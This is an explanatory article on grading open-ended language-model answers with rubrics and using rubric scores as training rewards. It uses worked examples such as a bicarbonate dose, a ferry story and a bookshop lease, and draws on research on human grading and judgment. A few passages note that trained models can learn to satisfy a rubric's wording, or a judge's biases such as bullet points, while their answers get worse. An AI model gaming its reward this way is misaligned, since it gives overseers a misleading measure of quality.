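# Judgment lost when open-ended answers are graded against listed criteria

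## What rubrics are and how they score and train language models

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays. Developers of language models, the programs that write text in reply to a request, adopted them to measure the quality of a model's answers. Since 2025 many researchers have also used rubrics to train models, rewarding answers that meet more of the criteria. Rubrics are most useful where no answer key exists, but whoever writes one must decide in advance what a good answer contains, and an excellent answer may be good for a reason not on the list.

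### Open-ended requests

A request is open-ended when many responses could satisfy it well and there is no single correct result to check them against. For example, a short story about two brothers who inherit a ferry could succeed as a comic monologue or as a quiet story in which the ferry never leaves the dock. If the owner of a small bookshop asks how to respond to a chain store across the street, advice to specialize could be as sound as advice to sell the lease while it is still worth something. A good research plan for finding out why some small towns keep their young people could compare census records across forty towns or follow thirty school leavers for five years.

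Developers can train models on mathematics problems and programming tasks with automatic checkers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that these checkers compare the output with a known solution or run tests on the code, then return a pass or a fail. They need a correct answer, which the ferry story doesn't have. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives creative writing, planning and roleplay as typical open-ended tasks, and describes quality in them as subjective and made up of many attributes.

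Many requests fall in between. A medical question can have one right dose and still leave room for better and worse explanations. Much of the published work on training with rubrics uses medical and scientific questions like this one, so its findings may not fully apply to fiction or business strategy.

### An overall score, graded dimensions and checklists

The judge is the person or language model that grades the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates holistic, analytic and atomic grading by how finely the judge must divide up the answer's quality.

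In holistic grading, the judge reads the answer and gives it one overall score, such as 7 out of 10, without computing it from separate criteria. The score can reflect anything the judge noticed, including things no one would have thought to list, but a reader can't tell from the score alone what the judge noticed.

Analytic grading divides quality into dimensions and gives each its own scale. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) includes a 100-point analytic rubric for Korean writing. Its 16 criteria allot 40 points to content, 10 to organization and 50 to expression. Several criteria have three levels of performance, while "creative content" is scored yes or no, for 10 points or none.

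In atomic grading, every criterion is a single statement that the answer either satisfies or does not, so the judge decides "whether" and never "how much", as Chen and colleagues put it. For *RubricBench* (2026), a collection of rubrics for testing judges, human annotators wrote two to ten such criteria per request, each covering exactly one constraint.

Educators have traditionally counted all three as rubrics. Chen and colleagues treat the holistic form as a precursor, since a single number is not a set of criteria. Research on training mostly uses the word in their narrower sense, in which a rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, each usually marked as met or not met. A judge who rates "style" from 0 to 10 can still credit unexpected merit, such as a device that the rubric's author never imagined, while a judge working through a checklist can credit it only if an item happens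 to cover it.

### Turning verdicts into a score

The usual way to combine the verdicts is a weighted sum: add the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, then divide by the total weight of all the criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, an early and much-used account of training with rubrics, write it in this form:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

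Here k is the number of criteria, each w is a criterion's weight, and each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between a request with seven criteria and one with twenty.

One of their medical rubrics is short enough to score by hand. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic should receive in the first four hours. Suppose a model replies: "The full deficit is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give only about 150 mEq over the first four hours, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous." (mEq stands for milliequivalents.) The table applies the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave their four labels in training, and shortens the wording of the criteria. They phrase a "pitfall" positively, so an answer earns the pitfall's weight by avoiding the error.

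| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × weight × 0.3) | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the adjusted dose | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Works the patient's weight and blood values into the explanation | Important | 0.7 | No |
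| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning about overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The criteria the reply meets have a combined weight of 4.3 out of a total of 5.3, so it scores 0.81. It loses most of the remaining weight by not repeating laboratory values that the question already gave. A hurried doctor might well prefer this reply, but a longer one that repeated the values and called the acidosis severe would score 1.0.

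In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this weighted fraction the conventional reward and compare it to recall, the share of the wanted material that a search finds. Like recall, the reward rises when an answer includes another wanted item, and redundant or mistaken material does not lower it unless a criterion covers that material. In RubricHub, a dataset that Ryu and colleagues describe as widely adopted for this kind of training, 90.2% of the criteria require something to be present and 8.6% require something to be absent.

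A criterion's influence on the total score can also differ from its assigned weight. Many systems that use a language model as a judge take its probabilities for "yes" and "no" and use the gap between them as a continuous score, rather than a flat yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures, for each criterion, the difference between the average score of answers that truly meet it and the average score of answers that do not. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by this difference, which varies a good deal, partly because judges are more decisive about clear criteria than about ambiguous ones. A criterion about word count could therefore easily change the total more than an equally weighted one about narrative voice.

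Nor is there an easy repair. When Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores so that every criterion had the same influence, one judge model put fewer groups of answers in the right order: 70.3% of them, down from 75.3%. (The right order, in this test, meant the order by number of criteria truly met.)

### How the score changes the model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. A rubric-trained model is trained with rubric scores as the rewards.

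The most common procedure in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics. The model first writes several different answers to the same request; Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16. A judge, in their case a small OpenAI model, scores each one against the rubric. The procedure then converts every score into an "advantage":

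advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are. An answer's advantage is positive if its score is above the group's mean and negative if it is below, and training makes the answer more or less likely accordingly. Methods of this kind usually include another term that keeps the model close to its starting point, so that no single round of scores changes it much.

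A group of four replies to the bicarbonate question shows the arithmetic. The reply above scored 0.81. The second applies the formula and recommends giving the whole 780 mEq at once, which meets one criterion and scores 0.19. The third gives the 150 mEq dose and the reason for caution but no calculation, and scores 0.49. The fourth meets every criterion and scores 1.00. The mean is 0.62 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so the advantages are +0.61, −1.40, −0.43 and +1.22. Training pushes the model most strongly away from the reply with the dangerous dose and most strongly toward the one with full marks, which is roughly what a doctor would want.

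Now suppose the model has improved and all four replies resemble the first, except that one adds a remark that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis. That remark meets the optional criterion, worth 0.3, and raises the reply's score from 0.81 to 0.87. The mean barely moves, but the spread is now tiny, and dividing by it magnifies the difference. The reply with the extra remark gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. The optional remark therefore earns a larger advantage than full marks did in the mixed group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's known biases, since questions on which the answers' scores hardly vary receive extra weight. If the scores do not vary at all, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *OR Else* (2026) makes the related point that the quality of the signal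 depends on how diverse the group's rewards are.

In the standard version, every word of an answer receives the same advantage. The model being trained does not receive the judge's separate verdicts on each criterion, or anything else the judge may have detected. Two stories that meet the same criteria receive the same advantage, even if one is far better.

The procedure is cheap enough for small research groups. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run on 402 requests, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts. A fifth of the requests were held back for validation. Fifty training steps cost roughly $12 in fees for the judge model. The average rubric score on the training requests rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the fourth and fifth.

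Some researchers use rubric scores less directly. One method from 2025 uses checklist scores to pick pairs of better and worse answers, then trains the model to favor the better answer in each pair.

### From school assessment to training reward

Rubrics come from educational measurement, where they turned unstated standards into explicit criteria that different markers could apply in the same way. *Art or Artifice?* (2023), a study of creativity in language models, calls rubrics one of the major tools for assessing writing. It cites Vaezi and Rezaei's rubric for fiction, which has nine elements, including plot, dialogue, setting, characterization and the narrator's voice. Professors of creative writing reviewed the list before Vaezi and Rezaei finalized it.

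Psychologists who study creativity had meanwhile developed the opposite approach. In Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique, people judge a poem or story without specific criteria. The disagreement over whether to list criteria for creative work therefore predates language models.

Early evaluation of language models was mostly holistic. People chose the better of two answers, or a strong model gave a single rating. Written criteria were first adopted for safety. Constitutional AI, published by Anthropic in 2022, used a fixed set of written principles to guide a model's feedback on answers, and in 2024 Rule Based Rewards used short written rules as a direct reward for safe behavior. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes a constitution, which applies the same principles to every request, from a rubric written for one request.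 The difference matters for open-ended work because a principle such as "Be honest and helpful" leaves a writer almost complete freedom, while a rubric for the ferry story might require the brothers to quarrel by the second scene.

Request-specific rubrics reached large scale in 2025. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, paired each of 5,000 dialogues with yes-or-no criteria from physicians. That same year, Gunjal and colleagues used such criteria to train models in medicine and science, with better results than training on only a 1-to-10 rating. Other groups used checklists to train models to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues say rubrics became training rewards in 2025 and 2026.

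### Who writes the criteria

For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Chen and colleagues consider expert-written criteria the gold standard for quality but too expensive for routine use.

The annotators for *RubricBench* had to draft their criteria without seeing any of the answers. They could include requirements that the request left unstated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for the elderly. The rule prevents annotators from shaping the list to suit a favorite answer, but it also means the list cannot include any merit they did not foresee.

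Language models write most of the rubrics used in training. For each medical or scientific question, Gunjal and colleagues gave a strong model a trusted reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria, each labeled by importance. They produced two sets of about 20,000 questions this way. A reference answer is a sensible basis for criteria when the question has a correct answer, such as a drug dose. For a story or a business plan, it would be one good answer among many, and criteria drawn from it could easily treat that answer's particular choices as requirements. Other methods derive criteria from the wording of the request, from contrasts between better and worse sample answers, or from records of past mistakes, and some keep revising the list during training.

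Shen and colleagues argue that experts' criteria are often precise but can leave gaps, while models can write any number of criteria but often produce generic, overlapping or misdirected ones. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, predict which of two answers people had preferred in a large public comparison. It was right 67.1% of the time without a rubric. Accuracy fell to 55.2% with a rubric that a model had written from the request alone, and to 64.7% when the model writing the rubric had also seen sample answers. Only their own method, which splits broad criteria into narrower ones and discards those that overlap or point the wrong way, raised accuracy above the no-rubric level, to 73.7%.

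### How widely developers use rubrics in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large models, describes a major developer's switch to rubrics for training on tasks that are hard to check automatically. For these tasks, DeepSeek dropped its conventional reward models, which are separate models trained on human ratings to output a single score. It replaced them with training data built around rubrics and a judge that reasons in writing before it scores. The judge is the same model that is being trained, so the model learns to answer and to grade at the same time.

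Rubric training is now common in published research, and at least one major developer uses it. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues called it a well-established framework, with its own datasets, specialized judges and techniques for refining the criteria. The older method, which learns from people's overall preferences, is still in use. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, by Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), describes reward models trained on millions of human preference judgments as the predominant means of aligning models with what users want. The researchers use rubrics to make such a model easier to understand, distilling what it has learned into written criteria.

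## How a list of criteria can misjudge an excellent answer

To grade an open-ended answer well, a reader has to see which considerations matter in that case, how much each one matters, and how the parts of the answer work together. A good editor reading a story set on a ferry doesn't decide beforehand how much the dialogue should count, because one version may depend entirely on its dialogue while another is better for having only a few grunts. A rubric writer settles most of these questions before any answer exists.

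The fullest account of how criteria can misjudge good work comes from university teaching. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) analyzes how academics grade essays, designs, performances and other student work with no single correct result. Sadler distinguishes "quality", which belongs to a work as a whole, from "a quality", which is one of its properties. A grade should report the quality of the whole work, but criteria cover particular properties. Expert judgments of quality are "configurational", a term Sadler takes from Abraham Kaplan, which means that they depend on how the parts fit together as well as on how good each part is.

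### Four ways to misjudge a good answer

The simplest failure occurs when the list omits one of the answer's merits. Suppose a rubric for the ferry story has criteria for vivid characters, convincing dialogue, a conflict between the brothers and a satisfying ending. One writer tells the whole story through notices pinned up at the dock: a timetable change, an apology, a lost dog. The brothers cross out each other's handwriting. The story loses points for having no dialogue and gains none for its form, which is the best thing about it.

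Any usable list will have gaps like this. According to Sadler, published essay rubrics commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but a collection drawn from such lists had more than 50 and could have been longer. Some qualities are also hard to list because an experienced reader may recognize them without being able to name them.

Merits can also interact, so that the whole is worth more or less than the sum. In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds the same amount whatever else the answer does. A rubric for the research plan about small towns that keep their young people might give credit for comparing forty towns and, separately, for following school leavers over five years. A lone researcher with one year's funding who promises both gets credit for both, although the combination makes the plan impossible. In a eulogy, by contrast, frankness about the dead man's faults could be cruel on its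 own, and jokes could be evasive, but together they may sound like forgiveness. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, any of which might matter in a given work. Sadler points out that the typical scheme makes no allowance for any of them.

A list can include the decisive consideration but give it too little weight. Suppose a restaurant owner asks how to bring in more customers on weekdays, and mentions being unable to pay the staff after March. The rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is "considers cash flow". A tenth of the score might be about right for most restaurants, but a plan that starts to bring in money in June is useless to this one. That plan can still meet the other nine criteria and score 0.9.

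Sadler calls adding up marks a "fully compensatory" rule, because high marks on some criteria can make up for low marks on others. Good presentation can then make up for barely addressing the question. The rule also penalizes a work for its shortcomings even when it is so outstanding in one respect that an assessor would rightly overlook them. By contrast, a conjunctive rule sets a minimum for every criterion, and a disjunctive rule requires a high enough level on only one. Sadler suspects that experienced assessors use rules like these without noticing, perhaps different ones at different grades, but does not recommend either as a general replacement for the weighted sum.

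Finally, the author of a list may write criteria that describe one way of reaching a goal instead of the goal itself. Suppose a clinic wants fewer missed appointments, and the author, with text-message reminders in mind, writes criteria about when the message goes out, what it contains and how patients can reply. An answer that proposes letting patients choose their own appointment times meets none of them. The author could easily have written "would reduce missed appointments", which covers both approaches. This mistake is an obvious risk when someone derives the criteria from a single good answer.

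These failures can happen even when the judge makes no mistake. A judge might misapply a criterion, for example by recording that the brothers never quarrel when they quarrel by refusing to speak to each other. A more careful judge would avoid that error. Judges also disagree more or less at random, because one is tired or reads a borderline phrase more generously, and averaging several verdicts reduces the effect. Neither remedy helps the story told in dock notices, because careful judges would all correctly report that it has no dialogue, and its average score would still be low.

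Sadler calls a scoring system indeterminate when it cannot reach a fully valid result from within its own parameters. Unlike ambiguity, indeterminacy cannot be resolved with more information. Sadler therefore predicts that, even if assessors made no errors, grading by criteria and grading holistically would give different results for many works.

### The bookshop chain and its lease

A chain of six bookshops asks a language model whether it should open an online shop. The chain describes its business at some length, and mentions that the lease on its largest branch expires in five months and that the landlord has not offered new terms. That branch earns most of the profit and stores the spare stock.

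Answer A presents a full business case and recommends opening in the spring. Answer B starts with the lease. The chain would have to pack online orders in that basement and pay for the website out of that branch's profits. The owners therefore cannot know what an online shop would cost, or whether they could afford one, until they know whether they are keeping the branch. B advises them to settle the lease first and explains what to do if they keep the branch and if they lose it.

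The rubric has eight criteria of equal weight:

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates demand for online orders | Yes | No |
| Compares the chain with online rivals | Yes | No |
| Estimates the cost of setting up | Yes | No |
| Estimates profit per order after postage | Yes | No |
| Proposes a way to attract online customers | Yes | No |
| Explains where staff would pack the orders | Yes | Yes |
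| Discusses at least two risks | Yes | Yes |
| Ends with a clear recommendation | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | **1.0** | **0.375** |

A good adviser would prefer B, because A's careful figures assume the chain will keep a basement it may soon lose. Suppose the model also wrote answers C and D, which are ordinary business cases that ignore the lease. Each meets six criteria and scores 0.75.

The group's scores have a mean of 0.719 and a standard deviation of 0.223. Group Relative Policy Optimization therefore gives A an advantage of +1.26, C and D +0.14 each, and B −1.54. Training pushes the model away from B more strongly than toward A, and slightly toward C and D, which both missed the point. B's reasoning about the lease becomes less likely along with the rest of the answer.

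The example is invented, so it shows how the failure happens but not how often. An overall score might not put B first either, because a judge impressed by A's thoroughness could easily rank the answers as the rubric did. But a judge who saw why the lease matters could take it into account in an overall score, which these eight criteria don't allow.

### What academics do when they grade by criteria

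Sadler describes six anomalies in university grading, which he identified and refined through conversations with academics in many fields.

In practice, markers form a view of the whole work as they read, noticing particular strengths and faults, and fill in the levels on the criteria afterwards, although in theory they judge each criterion first and then combine the results. A 1963 account of marking school compositions describes beginners who decided the total first, then divided it among the categories so that the marks added up.

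An assessor's overall judgment of a work can disagree with its scores on the criteria. A brilliant essay may not be outstanding on every criterion, and a mediocre one can do well on all of them. When this happens, assessors commonly adjust the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they believe in. They don't much like to talk about this, since it could look like fudging.

Sometimes the assessor knows that the appraisals disagree because a quality that is not on the list has turned out to be crucial to the work. Sadler calls this an emergent criterion. It is the anomaly that matters most for open-ended answers, because the assessor learned what to look for by reading the answer. Crediting the quality would break an implicit promise to students that only the published criteria count, but ignoring it produces a grade that the assessor thinks is wrong. As early as 1968, Marshall,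 whom Sadler quotes, recommended letting a work's distinctive features emerge on their own, arguing that only one or two items of any prepared list would fit.

The other three anomalies concern the lists themselves. Criteria that look distinct on paper overlap in use, and the first few may cover nearly everything significant about a work. Different teachers use different lists for the same kind of essay, and few people ask whether one list is as valid as another. Assessors often agree on a grade while disagreeing about the separate criteria that supposedly produced it. Some of that agreement could arise because many combinations of high and low marks add up to a middling total.

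Sadler uses these points to argue for overall appraisal. An assessor who judges the work as a whole can use criteria that emerge during reading and consider how the work's merits interact. He argues that this makes the appraisal "fuller" and therefore "truer". His claim is about what overall appraisal can do in principle, when assessors do it properly. He admits that traditional overall marking has a poor record, with assessors swayed by fatigue, bias and the quality of whatever they marked just before. He also concedes that the flaws of criteria do not by themselves justify overall appraisal, and that nobody has an independent measure of the "true" grade.

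Listed criteria can fully capture the quality of some open-ended work. If students design a solution to a technical problem, and its quality depends only on whether it works, how efficient it is, and how well it handles difficult cases, then those three criteria cover everything there is to judge, however inventive the solution is. A business strategy might come close to this if someone could test it, but usually nobody can before the grade is due.

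### Evidence for and against the argument

For *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) recorded 12 lecturers at two English universities thinking aloud as each graded two written assignments. In almost every case the lecturer arrived at a mark for the work as a whole, and none combined marks given to separate elements. Many first placed the work in a grade band, then used the written criteria to settle the exact percentage or to justify a decision they seemed to have made already. Only six of the 12 used a criteria sheet or similar document in marking. Five of those six taught in teacher education, and Bloxham and colleagues think experience of school assessment may have shaped their habits.

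Lecturers who referred to criteria while reading tended to check whether an element was present, without asking how good it was. One put a double tick in the margin to record that a student had covered the listed points. A model judge does something close to this with a checklist. It seems experts can also slip into checking for presence, though these lecturers still based the final mark on the work as a whole.

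The study supports the first of the six anomalies much better than the third. One lecturer said that a paragraph about levels of history would earn the student some credit, although the topic was not in the criteria, and another thought the published standard for a good grade was too low. But Bloxham and colleagues found only limited explicit evidence of lecturers deliberately going outside the criteria. The volunteer sample was small and weighted toward the humanities and social sciences. Thinking aloud may also change how people read, since it drew people's attention toward surface features in an earlier experiment that the study cites. The study also looked at how lecturers reach their marks, so it cannot show whether the marks are right.

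*Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) estimates how much each criterion counted toward the overall marks for exam essays in a British university department. Markers gave each essay an overall mark and also recorded a level for each criterion. The paper applies random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to 3,436 cases and compares the estimates with the weights that teaching staff expected. The estimates and the staff's expectations differed on which criteria mattered most. Some individual trees also suggested nonlinear effects, with criteria playing different roles at different levels of achievement.

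The weights staff set in advance differ from those behind the department's own considered judgments. One explanation, in line with Sadler's view, is that the real judgments are more complicated than a weighted sum. Another is that markers do not know what drives their marks. In that case, an overall mark may depend heavily on something the department never meant to reward, and no one would notice. According to the study, supporters of overall marking have mostly attacked criteria and left the validity of their own method largely unsubstantiated.

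Panadero and Jonsson (2020) reviewed 27 publications critical of rubrics in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*. They concluded that, with a few exceptions, the empirical evidence behind the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Several of the critics relied on anecdotes or their own experience. In *Revitalising rubrics*, Campbell and Bokhove summarize the review for teachers. They name Sadler as the main source for the claim that lists of criteria are inherently limited, and describe his evidence as mainly anecdotal.

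Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with colleagues, which limits what his argument can establish. A single clear case is enough to show that a list can misjudge excellent work, and Sadler says he is interested in whether discrepancies exist, not in how often they go each way. But anyone deciding whether to grade by criteria needs to know that frequency, and conversations with colleagues can't establish it.

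A more direct test went against him. In *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026) had two independent assessors grade each undergraduate essay, over four years. Every assessor gave both an overall score and a criterion-based one, and the two did not differ significantly for the same essay. Experienced assessors, however, agreed more closely with the final grade than less experienced ones.

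The result is hard to reconcile with the prediction that the two methods would give many works different grades. The prediction could still hold, because the same person gave both scores and could have made them agree, as in the second anomaly. Bioscience coursework also probably leaves less room than fiction for merits that the criteria don't anticipate. Even so, the gap between the two methods may be small for ordinary student essays, and the argument from indeterminacy may matter mainly for unusual work.

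An unlisted merit may also not really be a merit. To bring out the criteria that assessors use implicitly, Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues, in *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, asked 24 experienced British assessors in four subjects to distinguish between students' performances. The assessors varied in which criteria they chose, how they ranked them and how they scored them. So a criterion that emerges during reading may be one that other experts would accept once someone pointed it out, like the lease, or it may be one assessor's taste. Sadler's case for overall appraisal is much stronger for merits of the first kind.

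### Would a longer list solve the problem?

Missing criteria can be added to the rubric. A language model can write fifty criteria almost as easily as eight, and someone who has read answer B can easily write the one that was missing: "Recognizes that the chain must settle the lease first." The same goes for the dock notices, or any other merit a reader can put into words. But being able to add these criteria afterward does not by itself show that the rubric was merely incomplete.

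A criterion that someone can write after reading an answer may not be one that anyone could have written beforehand. Leaving aside merits that nobody can name, every excellent answer has some list that would give it full marks. But a rubric's author needs a single list that works for every excellent answer, including those nobody has thought of yet, and such a list may not exist.

The lease example favors a longer list because the request mentions the lease. A careful adviser writing the rubric might well have included it, so the omission would be more the rubric author's fault than the method's. But nothing in a request for a story about two brothers and a ferry suggests the dock notices, and a writer could have found countless other forms.

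Adding the criterion would not be enough anyway. With nine equal criteria, A scores 0.89, C and D score 0.67, and B scores 0.44. B is still last. Suppose the lease criterion has weight w and each of the others has weight 1:

score of A = 8 ÷ (8 + w)

score of B = (3 + w) ÷ (8 + w)

B scores higher than A only when w is greater than 5. The author would have to foresee the lease and also judge that it outweighs five of the other considerations combined. Some common weighting schemes don't allow one criterion to count for that much more than another. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, A would win by 0.71 to 0.56 even if the lease were the only essential criterion and all the others were optional.

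If the author gives the lease a weight of 6, B beats A by 0.64 to 0.57. But an answer that copies A and adds one sentence advising the owners to settle the lease first would meet all nine criteria and score 1.0, even though that advice makes its several pages of estimates premature. The author could fix this by rewriting the other criteria to require costs both with and without the branch, and so on. The rubric would then more or less describe answer B, and it would misjudge the next good answer that takes a different approach, such as selling online through another company's warehouse so that the basement no longer matters.

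Sadler similarly concludes that the further an author breaks quality down into criteria, the harder it becomes to restore the relationships that held the work together. He offers a demanding test of whether a list is good enough, which is to try to find, create or adapt two works: one that is undoubtedly outstanding but does not excel on every criterion, and one that is strong on every criterion but still not very good. The list covers quality to the extent that both attempts fail. The bookshop rubric fails this test on both counts, because B is the first kind of work and A is the second.

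One of two modest but stronger versions of the reply is to keep revising the list as answers come in, as some training methods already do. A merit missing from the list would then count from the second time it appears. The first answer to show it would still get no credit for it, and the revision depends on a reader noticing something valuable that the current list doesn't cover.

The other is to add an open-ended criterion such as "Raises anything the owners should settle before deciding". This would credit B without anyone having to foresee a lease. But to apply it, the judge has to work out what matters most in this case, and a checklist normally removes that kind of discretion. The criterion's weight also remains a problem. Sadler observes that when a scheme includes an item for overall assessment, it often has much the same status as every other item, and it counts a second time whatever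 the others already cover. As one criterion among nine, the open-ended criterion would leave B in last place.

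## Why evaluators' discretion is restricted in the first place

Giving discretion back to judges improves grading only if they use it well. Employers and universities have long dealt with evaluators who used it badly, and they adopted some of their more rigid procedures in response. If an overall score mostly reflects favoritism, carelessness or a preference for long answers, replacing it with a checklist loses very little.

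### Favorites and lobbying

Few jobs produce an accurate, objective measure of how well someone does them, so firms rely on supervisors' opinions. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, worked out mathematically what happens when supervisors like some subordinates more than others. In their model, a supervisor observes a worker's performance, reports on it to the firm, and takes some pleasure in seeing a favorite earn more or a disliked worker earn less. The firm has separate information of its own about the worker, and it fines the supervisor when the report strays from that information. The supervisor then does best by distorting the report by this amount:

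bias = liking for the worker × effect of the report on pay ÷ severity of the fine

Bias grows with the stakes because it depends on how much a rating affects pay. Supervisors who would otherwise have no reason to skew a rating will do so when a bonus depends on it. Prendergast and Topel cite several studies of real appraisals that found this pattern. In one, Navy supervisors considered the consequences of high and low ratings and gave whichever were most likely to bring about the result they wanted.

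When favoritism does more harm than good, the firm in the model gives the supervisor's opinion too little weight and "noncorruptible" measures such as seniority too much. The firm knows that a better estimate of the worker's performance is available, but using that estimate would corrupt it. Prendergast and Topel mention an economics department at a major American university that grants tenure to junior staff who have published six articles in refereed journals, including one in a top-five journal, and pays little attention to what senior colleagues think of the research. Another department awards points for publishing in certain journals and bases raises on the total. Both practices were allegedly a reaction to earlier favoritism. A young economist with one superb paper and nothing else would presumably fail the first department's test. The department seems to have thought this kind of loss,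 which a rubric can also cause, worth accepting.

In the model, rules are not always the better choice. Supervisors value their power over subordinates, so a firm that can charge them the right price for using it may do better to tolerate some favoritism. It is also hard to establish how common favoritism is in practice. The American Accounting Association's *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Forward-Looking Implications* summarizes a study in which supervisors gave higher ratings to subordinates they had known longer, and lower ratings where the age gap was larger. The higher ratings could reflect favoritism, or supervisors may know more about people they have worked with for years.

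Discretion can be wasteful even when the person who has it is fair. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argued that employees will spend valuable time trying to influence any manager whose decisions affect them. A well-designed organization therefore limits discretion, especially over decisions that matter a great deal to individual employees but little to the organization. For example, assigning the corner office by seniority might give it to someone who hardly cares about it, but employees have no reason to spend time campaigning for it.

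### What corresponds to this in training

Training a language model has an effect similar to lobbying its judge, because it makes the features of high-scoring answers more likely, including features that impressed the judge for bad reasons. Gunjal and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer rubrics, writing that reward models built from people's preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as answer length, formatting quirks and raters' biases.

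The judge's biases correspond to the supervisor's likes and dislikes, but the harm grows for a different reason. In the economic model, supervisors distort their reports more as the stakes rise. A model judge can do more harm without changing, because training increases the share of answers that benefit from its biases. Suppose a judge adds half a point for bullet points. In a one-off comparison, this might change a few close results. After several hundred training steps, almost every answer could have bullet points, including the ferry story.

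Fixed criteria make graders harder to influence. A confident tone does little to raise an answer's score when the criterion is whether it recommends about 150 mEq of bicarbonate over four hours. A model can still learn to meet the wording of the criteria while its answers get worse, but a rubric's author can at least read the list and see what the model is being rewarded for.

### Adding up against expert judgment

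Favoritism and lobbying are problems of motive, but a large body of psychological research suggests that honest experts with nothing to gain also combine information badly. In the usual test, an expert and a formula each predict something measurable about a person from the same facts, and researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed such studies in a 1954 book and found that formulas generally did better.

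Those formulas mostly had optimal weights, calculated from data on past cases. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that much cruder formulas also do better than people. Psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students from 1 to 5. Dawes took the students' entrance test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their undergraduate college from their application files, and added the three with equal weights. The sum correlated .48 with the faculty's later ratings. The admissions committee's ratings of the applicants correlated only .19, although that comparison covers just 23 of the students, because the committee's scale had changed from year to year.

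Dawes reports the same pattern in other studies. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome for human judges, for sums with random weights of the correct sign, and for equally weighted sums.

| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | .28 | .30 | .34 |
| First-year grades (judges from Illinois) | .33 | .51 | .60 |
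| First-year grades (judges from Oregon) | .37 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .39 | .48 |

The arithmetic explains part of this. Put m indicators on a common scale, and let each correlate a with the outcome and b with each of the others. Their plain sum then correlates with the outcome by

r = m × a ÷ √(m + m(m − 1) × b)

If four weak indicators each correlate .3 with the outcome and .2 with each other, their sum correlates .47 with the outcome. With eight such indicators, the correlation is .55. Each indicator is wrong about different people, so some of the errors cancel when the indicators are added. The exact weights matter much less than one might expect. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate .80 with each other. Giving grades slightly too much weight therefore does little harm, but an evaluator who weights them heavily for one applicant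 and lightly for the next adds errors that fixed weights would not add.

Dawes argues that people are good at knowing what features to look for and at judging each one, but bad at combining them. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, expert doctors examined biopsies, recorded features of each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients survived, but the recorded features did predict survival when a statistical model combined them.

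This is almost the reverse of Sadler's view that experts judge best when they consider how the parts of a work fit together. One experiment that Dawes reports seems designed to make the weighted sum fail. Experimenters showed people ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and grayness, and gave each ellipse a value that consisted entirely of interactions, by multiplying these features in pairs and adding the products (ij + jk + ik). An equally weighted sum of the three features still correlated .97 with this value, while the guesses of people who learned the true value after each guess had an average correlation of .84.

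The sum did so well because more of any feature never lowered an ellipse's value. Dawes calls such relationships conditionally monotone, and his case for linear models depends on them. Merits in open-ended work are not always related to quality in this way. For the lone researcher studying small towns, adding a second good method made the plan worse. The high correlation also describes the whole range of ellipses, so errors in individual cases can still be large. Under the same formula, features of 10, 0 and 0 are worth nothing, while features of 4, 3 and 3 are worth 33, though both sets add up to 10. A university admitting a class can tolerate a few such errors, but they could matter more in training, where the model moves toward whatever scores highest.

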